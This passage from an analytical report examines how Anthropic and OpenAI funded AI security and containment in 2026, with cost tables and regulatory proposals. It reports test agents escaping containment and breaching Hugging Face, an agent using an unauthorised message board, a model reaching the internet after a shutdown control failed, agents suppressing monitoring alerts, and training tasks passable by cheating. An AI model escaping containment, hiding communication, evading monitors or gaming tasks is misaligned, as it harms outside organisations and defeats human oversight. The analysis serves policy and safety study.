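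US Rep. Casar's office pointed out in a letter to Anthropic that the first incident happened in April and that the company did not notice it for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The dates come from Anthropic's own reply to Congress, so they are better evidence than its general statements about its monitoring. In a later assessment, Anthropic accepted that its checks before release had not shown that the models could behave so badly.

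A lack of money cannot explain the missing checks. For most tests, Anthropic had used automated tools to review only a sample of the records, after the test was over. Reviewing all of them would have used more computing, but very little compared with the $800 billion worth that the company has promised to buy. Within about a month of disclosing the incidents, Anthropic had built a system that blocks escape attempts as they happen and moved its riskiest internal hacking tests to stronger isolation. It could presumably have done the same in the spring if anyone had made it a priority. The owners of the outside systems had no say in how carefully Anthropic supervised its tests.

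Anthropic did face a shortage of qualified people in another part of its work. By the spring it was creating training exercises for its models faster than staff could check them for faults, such as tasks that a model could pass only by cheating. Models trained on faulty exercises can learn to behave dangerously. In April the company stopped all changes to the exercises for about a month so that the checking could catch up, and it found problems in more than 10% of them.

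### Six weeks to protect the weights

In November Anthropic applied a similar remedy to a whole model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, the main purposes were to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment, or how reliably it behaves as its developers intend.

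Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier Claude model from November to January, and more than 100 technical employees moved from developing more capable models to safety projects (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Amodei said that no incident prompted the decision. He may extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

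Delay is especially useful for protecting weights, because nobody can steal weights that do not exist yet. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to restrict access or close known weaknesses, the new model will be safer from its first day. Six weeks is too short to put up a shielded building or design a new chip, so the delay cannot bring Anthropic much closer to SL5.

Outsiders cannot easily confirm that training would otherwise have begun in November. AI developers often miss their own schedules, and a company that expected to be late anyway would benefit from calling the delay a safety measure. The transfer of 100 employees, about 2% of the workforce, is harder to explain this way because it took them off other projects. Anthropic has begun giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, and they may be able to check the schedule and how the company used the delay.

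### What the delay might cost

The following illustrative calculation assumes that the delay postpones the new model's launch by six weeks and that the model would raise Anthropic's revenue from the day it launched. The company would then lose six weeks of the extra revenue. Current revenue is $67 billion a year, and the last column compares the loss with the benchmark security budget of $500 million.

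| Rise in revenue from the new model | Revenue lost in six weeks | Share of a year's revenue | Multiple of a yearly security budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $390 million | 0.6% | 0.8 |
| 8.7% | $670 million | 1% | 1.3 |
| 20% | $1.6 billion | 2.3% | 3.1 |
| 50% | $3.9 billion | 5.8% | 7.8 |

A rise of 8.7% is modest for a company whose revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter, when, Mowshowitz thinks, its models had fallen behind in practical quality. The table also leaves out customers who would switch to a rival and never return. But the loss of profit would be smaller than the loss of revenue. If half the extra revenue would have paid for the computing that customers use, losing $670 million of revenue would reduce profit by only $335 million. The chips reserved for the new model can also do other work in the meantime.

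Even so, a short delay could easily cost Anthropic more than a normal year of security. If another $500 million could have bought the same protection by November, it would have cost less than losing $670 million in profit, and much less than losing customers. Anthropic chose to wait, which suggests that it was limited by capacity: it needed time from people who knew its systems and could not simply buy the protection. The opportunity cost of waiting is also high, which gives the company a reason to start training before its defences are ready. Another $131 billion would not solve either problem.

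The price also shows how Anthropic's interests can differ from everyone else's. Suppose a theft would cost Anthropic $10 billion and other people $90 billion, as in the earlier example. A delay that costs Anthropic $670 million in profit would then pay for itself only if it cut the chance of a theft by at least 6.7 percentage points. If Anthropic also counted the losses to other people, a cut of 0.67 points would be enough.

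*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose after the company announced the delay. The rise is poor evidence that the delay cost little. Before the listing, media reports had suggested that the company would seek a valuation of at least $1.5 trillion, and a $670 million cost would be less than 0.05% of that. Any other news in the announcement could have moved the share price by more.

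Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, and sometimes does not. The events of 2026 support Mowshowitz. Anthropic paused new features in April and delayed a model in November, but between those decisions it left an important set of tests poorly monitored.

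### The case for common rules

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued in September that AI had begun to improve much faster because it was helping to build its successors, and that developers should slow down so that safety work could keep up. He proposed that developers admit independent evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators. Amodei noted that some agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government support, probably because competition law restricts deals between rivals.

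The October prospectus was similarly cautious. Mowshowitz reads it as saying that Anthropic will accept evaluators but will not slow down on its own. In his account, the core of Anthropic's business plan is to have AI build better AI, and the company warns that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. The November delay, only a month later, shows that Anthropic will slow down alone for a few weeks, which is consistent with refusing to do so for much longer.

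Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He had argued in September that if they all slowed down together, none would have to sacrifice its commercial advantage.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined such a law. Developers would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model, let government agencies or licensed organisations test it, and give independent evaluators access to their work. They would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. The government could stop a company from training or releasing models above certain levels of capability if its safety and security had not improved to match.

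The last of these powers would do the most for security budgets. Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy required stronger security for more capable models, but the rule applied only to Anthropic, and the company dropped it. A law could impose the same requirement on Anthropic and its American competitors. Developers would then have to spend on security in order to keep training, rather than treating it as a competing use of staff and time.

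Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they comply with the new law, but he doubts that liability alone is enough. Limited liability is a good reason for that doubt, since it lets owners ignore any damage beyond the value of their company.

His proposals would suit Anthropic in some ways, because a company with billions in revenue can pay for tests and evaluators more easily than a small competitor can. He also rejects a halt to AI development, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian countries might then build powerful AI first. But the law he describes would restrict Anthropic too, and he wants states to be free to pass stricter laws.

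### Does the delay buy weeks or days?

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, welcomed the November essay but thought the delay would achieve little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in the group's model, postponing pretraining by six weeks delays the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The group thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

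Anthropic also plans an experiment that Lifland considers more promising. After training each model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model for research into more capable ones. The group expects that doing this throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. The 60 to 90 days in Amodei's proposed law would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These estimated delays come from a model with wide uncertainty. Lifland would prefer an immediate pause in AI research while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China.

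This criticism applies more to the delay as a way of slowing AI than as a way of protecting weights. Even if dangerous capabilities arrive only two or three days later, the new model may still benefit from six more weeks of security work. That benefit depends on what Anthropic finishes by January, which is hard for outsiders to judge from the company's roadmap. Anthropic shares the full roadmap with its staff and board but removes some details from the public version to avoid helping attackers.

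## OpenAI in 2026: what an incident changed in security spending

OpenAI slowed its own work more than three months before Anthropic announced its delay, but only after OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with little human direction. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack when agents left the test environment, reached the internet and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. About 700 agents took part, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. KQED reports that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without help, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own tests.

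OpenAI had about as much money in August as in June, but by August it was paying for safeguards it had previously gone without. A lack of money is therefore unlikely to have stopped it from paying for them earlier.

### What had held back containment

OpenAI already had much of the protection it needed. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company admits that it had not extended the safeguards on its public products to all its internal tests. It had deliberately relaxed them in the hacking tests to find out what the models could do. It also had automated monitors that read a model's reasoning and actions, but did not run them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its late-August monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company had expanded that system since July, so the older monitors might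 have done less well.

Staff also missed earlier warnings. In late May, a team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, along with cases of forbidden internet access, but the managers who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such missed signs. Passing on a warning costs almost nothing, so a bigger budget would not necessarily have helped.

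The table sets out the evidence for the more familiar explanations.

| Possible limit | Evidence | What OpenAI has not explained |
|---|---|---|
| Money | OpenAI had monitors and used them on other work | How much it spent on containment before July |
| Staff | It moved people to security, safety and alignment after the incident | How many people had worked on containment, and whether it had vacancies |
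| Deadlines | It resumed the hacking tests within days of the 5 July incident | Whether a launch date influenced the restart |
| Rivalry | It later said that pausing had a competitive cost | Whether fear of rivals had limited containment before July |

OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the internal uses and training runs that it considered most dangerous. Monitoring everything would have used computing that researchers wanted for other purposes, which may partly explain the choice. But the simplest explanation is that OpenAI underestimated how dangerous its own tests were.

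METR's investigation cannot settle the question. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's own inquiry or planned repairs. OpenAI chose which dates the investigators could examine and could remove confidential information from their report, although METR took no payment.

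California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, makes a harsher case in a lawsuit filed on 16 November, alleging that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments poorly and misled the public. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but publicly disclosed only 27. The state also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026).

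No court has yet tested these allegations. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If the attack was foreseeable, OpenAI could have budgeted to prevent it, but the reported allegations do not establish why it did not.

### What OpenAI paid afterwards

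OpenAI first responded by halting all frontier-model runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It then decided case by case which runs could resume. In August it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Its largest planned run remained on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentions "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no figure.

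Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that the security upgrades OpenAI made after July proved insufficient. On 20 September a research model gained internet access from a restricted training environment, and a shutdown control failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

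| Response | Whose security it pays for | Published cost |
|---|---|---|
| Two-week training pause in August, and a longer hold on the largest run | OpenAI's | No sum |
| Pause from 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI's | No sum |
| Monitoring of training and tests that use tools | OpenAI's | About 20% of the computing it monitors |
| Stronger isolation, training without live internet access, and a system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds | OpenAI's | No sum |
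| Reviews before a model moves from research to staff use, and from staff use to public release | OpenAI's | No sum |
| Tools, training and support for essential services | Other organisations' | $1 billion |

The details of offline training and the 35-second limit come from 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's November post, *Managing frontier AI risk*. The post also describes the reviews.

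OpenAI's $1 billion pledge provides subsidised access to its security tools, along with training and technical support, for organisations such as water utilities, electricity grid operators and community banks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). It does not fund containment at OpenAI itself. The article does not specify how long the money will last or how OpenAI values the access. For example, if OpenAI gives a utility a tool that normally sells for $100,000 but costs $30,000 to run, it could count the full price as its contribution while spending only $30,000.

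The pledge may also bring in business, because a utility that learns to use a discounted tool may later pay full price. Dotan, Weber and colleagues (2026) expect security to become a major line of business for both OpenAI and Anthropic in *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger*. Containment, by contrast, costs OpenAI money and largely protects outsiders, whom its agents might otherwise attack.

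### The cost beside revenue and computing

Dotan and colleagues report that in September OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year. The $1 billion pledge is at most 2.5% of that, even if OpenAI spends it all in one year and providing the tools costs as much as their normal price.

OpenAI's spending on its own security is harder to estimate. If monitoring adds 20% to the cost of the computing it covers, monitoring $1.5 billion of computing a year would cost OpenAI $300 million, or 0.75% of its revenue. Retailers and hotels reported spending that share of revenue on all their security. A spokesperson said that OpenAI would not pass the cost directly to customers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. The money would therefore have to come out of the company's margin or other spending.

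The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. By the same reasoning as for Anthropic's delay, a delay of that length to a model that would have raised OpenAI's revenue by 10% would have cost the company about $270 million in revenue. The longer hold on the largest run could have cost far more.

All these sums are small compared with OpenAI's computing plans. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, an average of $175 billion a year. The plans may have changed since, but even a small fraction of that spending would pay for the monitoring. But as at Anthropic, the commitments depend on growing revenue, which makes delay riskier.

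### Why an incident releases money

An incident changes the risk estimate that a budget depends on. Suppose a developer's managers think there is a 90% chance that their tests are safe, with a 1% yearly risk of a serious escape, and a 10% chance that they are dangerous, with a 30% yearly risk. Combining these gives a yearly risk of 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30%, or 3.9%. An escape would cost the company $1 billion, and a monitoring system costing $50 million a year would halve the risk. The system seems to reduce the expected loss by only $19.5 million a year, so the managers reject it.

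Then an escape happens. This is much more likely if the tests are dangerous, so by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, the chance that they are dangerous rises from 10% to 77%:

(0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.77.

The estimated yearly risk rises to about 23%, and the same system now seems worth about $117 million a year. The managers approve it, although neither its price nor the company's cash has changed. Spending more after an incident can therefore be a sensible response to new evidence. However, OpenAI could have learned much of this from the warnings in May, without an attack on another company.

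Regulators and courts can also make a company pay for harm that would otherwise fall on others. Fifteen states demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California is seeking $2,500 from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, for every proven violation of its competition law. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total penalty would be $400,000, which OpenAI earns in about five minutes. If it counted a million misled customers as a million violations, the total would be $5 billion. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and change its practices, which could cost much more than $400,000.

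The lawsuit cannot have caused the August pause, because Bonta filed it three months later. OpenAI may have expected legal trouble, but it had another reason to slow down. On 7 August it concluded that Astra, a model it was about to release, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety policy. Some of the new spending might therefore have happened without the incident.

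A public failure also makes delay easier to defend, because customers and investors who would resent an unexplained pause may accept one after a break-in. Rivals are less able to take advantage of the pause if they are checking their own tests, as Anthropic was after it found similar incidents.

### Equifax after 2017

In an earlier case, hackers stole personal data on about 147 million people in 2017 from Equifax, a US company that keeps records of people's borrowing. They got in through a software flaw for which a fix had been available for about two months. Richard Smith, who had just resigned as chief executive, told Congress that Equifax had spent about $250 million on security over the previous three years. That is roughly $83 million a year, or 2.5% of its 2017 revenue of $3.4 billion, so its spending was not unusually low by common benchmarks.

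In a later settlement with consumers, Equifax agreed to spend at least $1 billion on data security and related technology over five years, an average of $200 million a year. That is about 2.4 times the earlier rate. The true increase could be smaller, because "related technology" is a broad category and Smith's figure may have covered fewer kinds of spending. The $1 billion is also a legal minimum, and what Equifax actually spent may have differed.

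The Equifax case supports the claim that an incident can increase security spending, but the law also played an important part. Equifax accepted the minimum to settle a lawsuit, so the figure does not show how much it would have spent voluntarily. The breach was also exceptionally large and public. Most breaches in the British survey of firms described earlier led to no increase in security spending, so Equifax and OpenAI are poor guides to what happens after an ordinary breach.

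### How long the money lasts

Pauses are temporary, and staff who move to security can move back. OpenAI's monitoring should last longer because the company now requires it for every training run and test in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. But researchers who want more computing power will see every day how much of it the monitoring uses, and they may press for exceptions.

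Quiet years also weaken the case for spending. In the invented example, if the managers updated their estimate after each year without an escape, it would fall from 23% to 12% after five years. After six, the $50 million system would seem to be worth less than it costs. That conclusion would be wrong if the system had prevented escapes, because removing it would bring back the danger. Similarly, Microsoft's 2002 order to put security first gradually lost its force.

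OpenAI may need to spend more each year to keep the same level of protection. According to Boone, it reported in October that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, and a month later that more capable models are harder to supervise. If OpenAI goes public, as it plans to, shareholders may ask why these costs keep rising when nothing has gone wrong.

Equifax's settlement protected its security budget for a fixed period. Regulators also required an outside assessment of its security every two years. OpenAI has so far adopted most of its new measures voluntarily and can reverse them, although a court could make some of them compulsory if California wins.

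### Could common rules replace the next incident?

OpenAI has called for rules that would apply to its rivals too. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Two months later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI can exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits would rise as confidence in safety grew.

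Like Anthropic, OpenAI argues that a developer who holds back alone can fall behind competitors, and it says its own pause weakened its competitive position, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). A common rule could also make a developer buy the $50 million monitoring system while the estimated risk was still 3.9%, by barring further training without it.

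The proposal leaves open where the first limit would be and how a developer would pass it. The model mainly responsible for the July attack was for internal research only, so a rule that covered only public releases would not have applied to it. It was also comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, a less capable model than Astra, so a limit that took effect only at the "critical" level might have come too late. OpenAI wants the first check to measure how well people can monitor a model, which is closer to what went wrong in July. But a developer could pass that check and still leave its monitors switched off during tests.

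Enforcement would also be difficult. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes limits that AI companies would agree on among themselves. Such an agreement would bind only the companies that joined, and they could leave when it became expensive. A binding rule would need a government to enforce it and inspectors who could choose what to examine, unlike METR's investigators, who worked at OpenAI's invitation. If California is right about the undisclosed incidents, regulators could not rely on companies to report their own failures.

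OpenAI made both proposals after the July attack, so an incident helped prompt even these rules. But under them, one company's failure could raise spending at every company, without the others having to suffer one too. Waiting for further incidents would be riskier. One of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot and "might be the last one we get". That personal judgement is hard to test, but the July attack did limited damage, and a more capable model could do much more before anyone stopped it.
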